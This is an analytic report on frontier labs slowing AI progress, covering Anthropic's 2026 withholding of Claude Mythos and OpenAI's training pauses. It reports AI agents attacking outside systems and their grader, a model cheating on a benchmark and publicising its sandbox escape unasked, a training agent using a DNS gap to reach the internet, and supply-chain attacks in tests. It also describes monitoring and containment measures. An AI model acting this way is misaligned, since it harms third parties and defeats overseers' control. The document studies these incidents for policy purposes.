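# Should the leaders of frontier AI labs slow AI progress by holding back models or accepting taxes and limits on data centres?

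## What can be slowed, and who could slow it

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. The main US labs are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. During 2026, several people, including some who run these companies, argued that the models were improving faster than anyone could learn to make them safe, and proposed ways to slow the improvement.

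A lab can slow AI progress itself by keeping a finished model from its customers, delaying the training of the next one, or restricting what its researchers do with a model once they have it. Other measures need a government, which could tax computing power (usually called compute) or stop the construction of data centres, the buildings full of chips on which labs train and run their models. Lab leaders cannot pass such a tax or ban, but they can support it, accept it or lobby against it.

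Most of these measures would fall well short of halting AI progress. Their aim is usually called "pacing". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) used the word to mean slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, while training continues. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The case for slowing down, and the doubts

One of Amodei's two reasons is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating a large group of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. The targets included systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to break into the software that graded their performance. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei thinks a later swarm that is more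 capable and equally misaligned, meaning as prone to pursue aims its developers did not intend, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked machines within six to twelve months. This is one executive's guess, for which he gives no calculation. But milder incidents of the same sort happened at other companies, including his own, so it is hard to blame the July attack only on carelessness at OpenAI.

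His other reason is that AI models now do much of the work of building AI models. In June 2026, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Volume of code is a poor measure of progress, as Anthropic concedes, and these are a company's figures about itself. Outsiders have found signs that point the same way, though. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story of November 30, 2026. At OpenAI, going by the figures in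 Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to the Codex coding tool merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, against 2 percent a year before. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in the field.)

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. It is called "full" once no human takes part. Anthropic said in June that the field had not reached full recursive self-improvement and might never reach it, but that it could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for.

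A slowdown is only worthwhile if someone uses the extra time. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause failed on this point, because no one could have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two of such study before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk.

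One argument against slowing AI is that its benefits would arrive later. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and on that forecast a year's delay would mean more deaths. Another is that rivals could get ahead. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first, and he estimated that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

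Other critics doubt the danger. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that the growing share of code written by AI is a sign of a helpful technology, not a great leap. He also gave a slowdown "zero chance" of happening. The same article noted that Anthropic had called for the option of a pause only days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) collected other cynical explanations for restraint. The leading labs may want to keep competitors from catching up, may want to cut spending before a stock-market listing, or may have run out of chips.

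It is reasonable to suspect that a lab is holding a model back because it lacks chips, but the model is still held back whatever the reason. Whether this slows AI progress depends on what the lab does in the meantime.

### Where each measure acts

Somebody has to build the data centre long before a frontier model exists. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, and the largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists three uses for a lab's chips: serving customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. A chip can be used for only one of these at a time.

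Capability research starts with experiments, in which staff try out ideas at small scale, generate training data and settle on a training recipe. Pretraining comes next. In this first and largest stage of full-scale training, the model learns its general abilities from a very large body of data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the developers' software adjusts it according to how well it does. Employees then start using the model in their own work, and the lab may later release it to customers.

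| Measure | Who decides | Where it acts | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model from customers | The lab, sometimes the federal government | Release | Research, with the withheld model's help |
| Delaying training | The lab | Pretraining or RL | Experiments, data work, sales of existing models |
| Limiting a model's use in research | The lab, or a legislature for all labs | Use inside the lab | Sales and safety research |
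| Taxing compute | Congress or a state legislature | Purchase or use of chips | Everything, at a higher price |
| Restricting data-centre construction | Congress, states, counties and towns | Before any chip runs | All work on existing chips |

The first row needs a qualification, because a lab does not always have the final say over who may use its product. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Limits on research use can be a fixed waiting period after training, during which nobody may use the new model to make later models more capable, or a cap on compute for capability work.

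Delaying training may be the most direct way to slow a lab, but the run that produces a finished model uses only a small part of the lab's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about 10 percent of that on the final runs of the models it released. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Final runs took about 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. A lab that postpones a pretraining run can continue nearly all of its other work, and the later run may use better methods. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a run was postponed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile newsletter post about Anthropic's delay of November 2026, fairly points out that nobody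 outside the company had seen the original date.

Measures on chips and buildings are far easier to see, but they affect many more people. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A tax or building ban would therefore fall mostly on companies that are not training frontier models, unless it exempted them. A frontier lab with money could also respond by renting capacity from another company. Anthropic and Google already rent part of SpaceX's data-centre capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Because data centres take two years to build, a ban on new projects that spared sites already under construction would leave the supply of chips growing for a good while after it passed.

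### Why withholding a model need not slow the lab

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment makes the system available to customers or the public. A model that no customer has used may already be writing code, designing experiments and launching training runs for its developer. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because a lab's own use of its best models helps determine which products exist later and how soon.

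Withholding a dangerous tool makes obvious sense if the aim is to keep it from criminals. But it doesn't restrict the use of AI inside the lab, which is where AI speeds research up. It may not make the lab itself much safer either. Employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including some that comply with any request, and the models may have permission to run code on company servers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also notes that it is unclear whether companies test internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they sell, and that outsiders can only speculate about this. In the July incident, OpenAI was testing the agents and no customer was involved.

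Withholding a model could still slow a lab indirectly, most obviously by reducing its revenue. Using press reports of Anthropic's own projections, Epoch AI estimated the company's 2025 revenue at about $4.5 billion, its spending on compute to serve customers at $2.7 billion and its spending on training at $4.1 billion. On these figures, the revenue left after paying to serve customers would cover less than half of the training spending. A lab in that position depends on its investors, and it can go some months without a new product if they stay patient, but they may not. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and a missed launch is riskier for a company with bills of that size. In its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors"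 and cost it revenue.

But Gan's three uses of compute also imply an opposite effect, because chips that are not serving a new model to customers are free for research. Serving customers took a little under a third of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, according to Epoch AI, though only part of that capacity would come free because customers would keep using the old model. For a lab that is short of chips but has plenty of cash, withholding a model might even speed research up a little.

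A lab that withholds a model also gets no data on it from customers, whose complaints and unusual requests show the lab what to fix. Employees supply some of the same information, and it is unclear how much the lab loses.

The last way that withholding a model can slow progress is by slowing competitors. When a lab releases a model, others can train on its output (distillation), study its behaviour for clues to how the lab made it, or just learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax drew more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Withholding a model prevents most of this and removes a product that rivals would have felt they had to match. I expect this to slow rivals, but only partly. Similarly, in Gan's model of three racing labs, when one lab cuts its research to the pace that would suit all three, the others slow down only part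 of the way.

### How fast the frontier moves, and what drives it

Models become more capable from year to year because labs train them with more compute and get more out of each unit of compute through better methods and data. How much a lab gets out of each unit is called algorithmic efficiency, and the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency is called effective compute. If a new method lets a lab reach the same capability with a third of the compute, the effective compute of its existing chips triples.

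Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval: fourfold to sixfold). More chips account for less than half of that growth, with a median share of 40 or 48 percent depending on how many leading models the analysis includes. The rest comes from better chips and longer training runs, which a ban on new data centres would not directly prevent.

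Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. (The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses the same approach, and the best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.) They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

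*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But *k* differed a good deal between the three families, and the plausible range for the yearly factor runs from 1 to 50.

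Other estimates scatter widely around this one. Two earlier studies put it at about threefold. Anson Ho's own best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, but it measures something slightly different, which is how fast the minimum compute used to train a model at a given level falls. Three to six is a cautious working range, and the true figure could easily lie outside it.

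If a lab's training compute grows fivefold in a year and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times. If its methods become six times as efficient, its effective compute grows 5 × 6 = 30 times. If a law froze the lab's training compute completely while its methods kept improving at the same rate, its effective compute would still grow three to six times a year. The lab would need about two and a half years (at threefold) or a little under two (at sixfold) to make the progress it would otherwise have made in one. A complete freeze would therefore slow progress substantially but would not stop it, and no measure now under consideration would go that far.

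Restricting research compute has a similarly muted effect in Gan's model. There a lab starts with half its compute in capability research and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the lab puts a share *x* of its compute into research instead, the time *T* in months follows from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

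Halving the share to a quarter gives 22.1 months, a delay of about four months. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises only with the square root of compute, so half the chips still yield about 71 percent of the pace. Gan also assumes that a lab's stock of chips doubles every six months, so the slower lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages. The inputs are assumptions, several borrowed from a published scenario, and a different exponent would change the answer.

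Both calculations treat compute and methods as more separable than they probably are. Ho suspects that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from better data and from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. To the extent that he is right about those innovations, freezing compute would also hold back efficiency, and the slowdown would be greater than calculated above. Experiments to find better methods also need chips. However, Ho observes that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

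If AI models take over more of the work of finding better methods, efficiency could grow faster than its past trend, and a limit on training compute would then hold back a smaller share of total progress. But models doing research also need chips. Anthropic expects that under full recursive self-improvement, the pace would depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems found further efficiencies. A limit on chips would therefore matter more when human researchers contributed least to progress.

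## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos from the public, February to June 2026

Anthropic's employees began using Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, on February 24, 2026, but the public could not use a model of that class until June 9, fifteen weeks later. The February date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a safety report published on April 7. Early signs in training had worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely.

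### The delay and the release

The main worry was the model's skill at breaking into computers. Most software contains some flaws that an attacker can exploit, and a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about is called a zero-day vulnerability. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, and write working attacks on them, with very little human help. In one test the company gave its models a set of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn these into attacks. The previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit only one of the underlying bugs, and not reliably. Mythos Preview exploited four. (The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so these attacks would not all have worked on a real user's machine.)

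Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7 but offered it only to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Google, one of the launch partners, is a rival frontier lab, though the terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work.

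Anthropic delayed the public release to give defenders a head start on attackers and to give itself time to build classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It planned to try the new classifiers on a weaker model first. Anthropic did not present the delay as a way to slow AI research. Its own safety rules did not require the delay, because the company had judged the risk of catastrophe from Mythos Preview to be low, so it could end the delay whenever it chose.

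The one well-known precedent was GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs of English. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version and released the model in stages over about nine months, starting with the smallest version. Amodei led the research team that built it, as Tech Trenches points out. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, and people have cited it ever since as a false alarm. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defends OpenAI's decision as reasonable at the time, because the company did not know what a flood of machine-written text would do. He thinks the case for withholding Mythos was much more concrete, since anyone with a credit card could have obtained attacks on nearly all the world's software if Anthropic had released it. That seems right, because Anthropic could point to specific flaws that its model had already found, whereas OpenAI was guessing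 about GPT-2.

Mowshowitz's *AI #165* notes that unauthorised users from an online forum got into Mythos in April. Tech Trenches dates the breach to the day of the announcement. A few intruders are a much smaller problem than a public release, but the breach shows that withholding a model from the public depends on the security of everyone with access.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, meaning the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards, only to vetted partners. The public got Fable 5, with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When the cybersecurity classifier triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so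 Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

So the public got most of the new model's abilities in June, but not the one that had caused the delay. Anthropic has since gradually widened access to that ability. In October it set up three access tiers for security professionals who pass its checks, and it blocks fewer of their requests.

Fable 5 also came with a classifier that screens for requests that would help someone build a frontier model, such as work on pretraining pipelines or AI chip design. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. This is the only part of the release meant to slow AI progress, and it applies to outsiders. Anthropic's own staff were using Mythos 5 for research and engineering at the time.

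Soon after the launch, Fable 5 became unavailable for about 18 days, probably because of the Commerce Department's June order to cut off all foreign nationals. An online service seldom knows its users' citizenship, so the quickest way to comply would have been to switch the model off for everyone. If the order was the cause, the government imposed this suspension, unlike the spring delay. The order may also have slowed Anthropic's own research, because "all foreign nationals", taken literally, includes its foreign researchers, who would have lost access to the best model.

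### How long Anthropic was alone

Withholding a model with a dangerous ability protects people only until someone else releases a model that has it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests that allow a rough estimate of how long that took with Mythos Preview. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt.

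OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on April 23, also completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had previously solved Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*).

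| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview | 0 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and names its partners | 42 |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| May 13 | AISI reports on the newer version of Mythos Preview | 78 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 105 |

By this measure, Anthropic's lead lasted until 58 days after its staff got Mythos Preview, which was only 16 days after the public learned of the model. A rival model that had matched Mythos Preview's April score was on the market for the last 47 days of the delay.

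The equal scores in April don't prove equal ability, because ten attempts are very few. A model that succeeded 45 percent of the time on average would score 3 or lower in about a quarter of such tests, and 6 or higher in another quarter. The Cooling Tower result suggests that Anthropic was still somewhat ahead in May. The Decoder also calls the OpenAI model in AISI's comparison GPT-5.5-Cyber, which may differ from the version that ordinary customers received. If OpenAI's public version refused most hacking requests, the dangerous ability stayed unavailable to the public for longer than 16 days. The simulated networks are also easier targets than many real ones. Anthropic notes that outside testers' simulations of this kind had no active defences.

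Still, Anthropic's lead appears to have been short. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics made a similar comparison across a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and found GPT-5.5 roughly level with Mythos Preview. OpenAI must have been well into developing GPT-5.5 before April 7, so withholding Mythos could not have delayed it much. Anthropic also announced the model and published detailed test results, so competitors knew that such a model was possible. Withholding it did make it much harder for them to train on its output, which probably mattered more to labs further behind.

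### Whether research slowed inside Anthropic

There is no sign that the delay slowed Anthropic's own research. By May, near the end of the delay, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's merged code. Anthropic reported that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

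Mythos Preview was also better at research tasks than earlier models. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, Opus 4.6 reached 34-fold, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Mythos Preview sometimes cheated by moving work outside the timed part, but Anthropic excluded those attempts from the score.

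In another test, Anthropic took 129 real research sessions in which an employee had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked the models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. The test is biased against the humans because Anthropic selected moments when they had chosen badly, but the improvement between models is informative.

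The 52-fold speedup was on a narrow task with a clear score, making a fixed piece of code run faster. Most research is harder to grade, so the result doesn't show that research sped up by the same amount. Technical staff surveyed by Anthropic put their output with Mythos Preview at about four times what it would have been without AI. The company estimated that this raised the overall pace of progress by a factor of less than two, because experiments also need compute. It thought doubling the pace would take a gain in staff output roughly ten times as large.

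Those two statements allow a rough calculation if progress rises as a fixed power *e* of staff output. If a 40-fold gain in output is needed to double the pace, then 40^*e* = 2 and *e* is about 0.19. A fourfold gain in output then multiplies the pace by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. Over the 105 days of the delay, Anthropic's researchers would have made as much progress as they would in about 137 days without AI, a gain of about a month. The researchers already had Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview must have added less than that.

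The estimate depends on a staff survey and on Anthropic's judgment of how much compute limits research, and either could be far wrong. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by the autumn suggests a larger effect, though it covers a later period and only well-specified tasks. But on Anthropic's own numbers, even keeping Mythos Preview from its researchers for the whole period would have delayed the company's progress by only a few weeks, and keeping it from customers probably delayed its research less.

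The company's products show no pause either. Opus 4.7 came out in April, Opus 4.8 was on sale by June 9, and the newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the first on AISI's tests. Mythos 5 was more capable still, and Anthropic judged that it fit the expected trend of improvement. A slowdown caused by lost revenue might take more than four months to appear, since labs usually order chips well in advance, but it would have to be large to be noticeable against growth of this kind.

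Withholding Mythos Preview from customers did not prevent risks from its use inside the company. In one test, an early version that employees were already using was told to break out of a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

### What the delay cost Anthropic

In October 2026, Amodei replied on X to Nathan Calvin, who had questioned how serious Anthropic was about safety. Amodei wrote that releasing Mythos to everyone would have made far more economic sense, and that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He listed the delay among several decisions that he said had been good for safety and expensive for the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints the post in full.

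He gave no revenue figure, but the dates above make the claim plausible. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale on the day it was announced, the model would have had no rival for about 16 days by AISI's measure. A February release would have extended that to 58 days, though the February model was an early version and may not have been ready to sell. By June Anthropic had no lead left on this measure. But Mythos Preview was also strong in many areas besides hacking, and Anthropic may have stayed ahead in some of them for longer.

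Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list had a substantial cost, and he doesn't suspect a hidden scheme behind any of them. But he thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice, in ways the public could not always see. He does not say whether Mythos was one of these cases. He made the same point in December, when Amodei again cited the company's record of giving up revenue and commercial lead (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). For Mythos, a shortage of chips is an obvious possibility. Serving a large new model to millions of customers takes a lot of compute, and a company that couldn't have done so in April would have lost less by waiting. Amodei's account and this one could both be partly true, and outsiders would need Anthropic's compute records to judge how much each explains.

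Anthropic gave up a lead in products but kept whatever lead it had in research, because its staff used the model throughout. A June post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, explains why some people who worry about AI risk want Anthropic to have such a lead. They hope that a safety-minded lab will get clearly ahead and then use its lead to slow down as it approaches automated AI research. On that view, the spring delay was a mixed result. Anthropic showed that it would give up commercial advantage for safety, but it did so to help cyber defence and did not slow its own research. The revenue it lost might have helped to pay for a real slowdown later.

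### What defenders gained

The best argument for the delay is that it gave people time to repair software. On the day of the announcement, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, called the restriction necessary to give the industry time to prepare (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). In Project Glasswing's first weeks, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Some were very old, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's maintainers had fixed it by April 7.

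After a flaw is found, someone has to write a repair, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Anthropic reported in June that the model was finding flaws faster than people could fix them. Amodei says that many companies secured their systems before hacking-capable models became widely available, but he does not say how many companies did so or how many flaws they fixed. The number of repairs installed by April 23, when GPT-5.5 came out, would be a better measure of the benefit of withholding the model than the number of flaws found.

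GPT-5.5's launch caused no cyber catastrophe, and sceptics conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. This is some evidence for their view, but it is weaker than it looks because the partners had been repairing software for weeks by then, OpenAI may have blocked the most dangerous requests, and serious attacks can take months to plan or discover.

The delay also gave Anthropic time to work on its classifiers. Testers inside and outside the company tried to get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult, though not impossible. The classifiers let Anthropic sell its strongest model without selling the hacking skill, which remained a benefit after OpenAI released a comparable model. In November, Anthropic again held back some newer models until its misuse classifiers improved.

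A longer delay would have made the software safer only as fast as maintainers could write fixes and users could install them. Many of those maintainers are volunteers on open-source projects. Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that support such work, much less than the $100 million it set aside for finding more flaws.

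## OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model, August to September 2026

OpenAI paused training twice between July and October 2026, and in late September it dropped a model it had planned to release in October. These pauses are a better test of whether a lab can slow itself down than Anthropic's spring delay, because they stopped work inside the company. Anthropic's delay made customers wait without holding up its researchers.

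| When | What OpenAI stopped or withheld | Trigger | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, probably from late July | RL on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack | Smaller runs resumed under stricter controls |
| Until August 28 | Its largest planned RL run | The attack, and signs that a new model, Astra, was a serious hacking risk | New rules for training environments |
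| From September 3 | Astra's strongest hacking abilities | OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the model | Testers first, then more defenders |
| September 20 to October 1 | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet from a training run | Simulated attacks, then repairs |
| Reported September 28 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | No new date reported |

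### The August pause

After the July attack, OpenAI first stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one by one to decide which could restart. It also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI disclosed this on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apparently after the two weeks had ended.

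OpenAI chose to pause RL because it considered frontier RL runs, along with employees' use of its models, the riskiest work it did. In both, a capable model has access to tools and networks. OpenAI did not announce a halt to pretraining. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI later said that the pause "did not halt all research".

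A second worry was Astra, a model then in development. On August 7 OpenAI said that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules that the company had written and could change. Those rules required OpenAI to slow work on the model until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily.

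OpenAI delayed its largest planned RL run for longer than the rest. It first wanted evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and its models behaved well. It also required stronger barriers between training runs and the internet, so that an agent that broke through one barrier would still not get out. It extended its monitoring to all RL and tool-using tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower AI investigators that use more. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

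OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the big run started on August 28 and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI had discovered on July 20 that its agents had a part in the attack, so it held the big run for at most 39 days. It called the run "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether the run had begun before the pause. If the run was due to start in late August anyway, the pause delayed it very little.

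### Astra goes on sale

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. Another test used 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and during it Astra found and exploited two others that nobody had known about.

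OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. It gave a small group of testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the ordinary version, it refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers check what gets past the model. As with Anthropic's Fable 5, these limits don't slow research at the lab.

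The restrictions on Astra's development delayed it, but probably not by much. Only 27 days passed between the August 7 warning and the release, and OpenAI had not announced an earlier date. Astra was trained in OpenAI's largest run to date, using more than 100,000 graphics chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At least some of that training must have happened before the pause, since OpenAI was already testing the model's hacking ability in early August.

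OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not attack anyone on its own initiative. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks in a simulation and left the surrounding security systems exposed, to see whether the models would attack those systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

AISI's result was much less reassuring. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that, in simulation, AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off, so customers may never see this behaviour. But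 the result is a reason to be careful with a restart that depends on the lab's own tests, because a model can pass one test of restraint and do badly on another.

### The September pause

The next failure came less than a month after the big RL run started. On September 20 an agent in training was looking for information about a person. Its permitted tools turned up little, so it tried other routes and found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses. It used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have direct internet access and nobody had asked it to test the network's defences.

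La Opinión's *OpenAI frena el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person responded three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff needed about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. The plan for acting on alerts therefore failed, even though the monitoring built in August worked. If this alert was of the highest priority, OpenAI missed its own 30-minute limit by about two hours.

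OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, but responded more broadly than it had in August. It stopped the affected run, then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and some research continued. OpenAI said it would resume the paused work only after closing the gap and testing the system with new simulated attacks. It abandoned the model involved and planned a new run with better alignment training.

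The halt to tool use matters because a model can't run code or experiments for researchers without tools. OpenAI's researchers presumably went back to older models, which would have slowed their work somewhat but still given them some help from AI.

The public learned of the pause on Friday, September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI's own account of the pause starts with the September 20 escape, although the timing of the announcement made the website incidents look like the cause. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

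OpenAI "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of our frontier models on October ...", 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. (Inference means running a trained model.) That count starts on September 20, the day of the incident, when OpenAI stopped only one run. The wider pause began between then and the announcement on September 25, so it lasted between 6 and 11 days.

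During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up that let them escape their enclosures, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites depend on. OpenAI repaired what the agents had found and concluded that no remaining route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. It had already spent weeks strengthening the same environments after July. The second pause clearly made them safer, but it also showed that OpenAI had missed a lot during the first.

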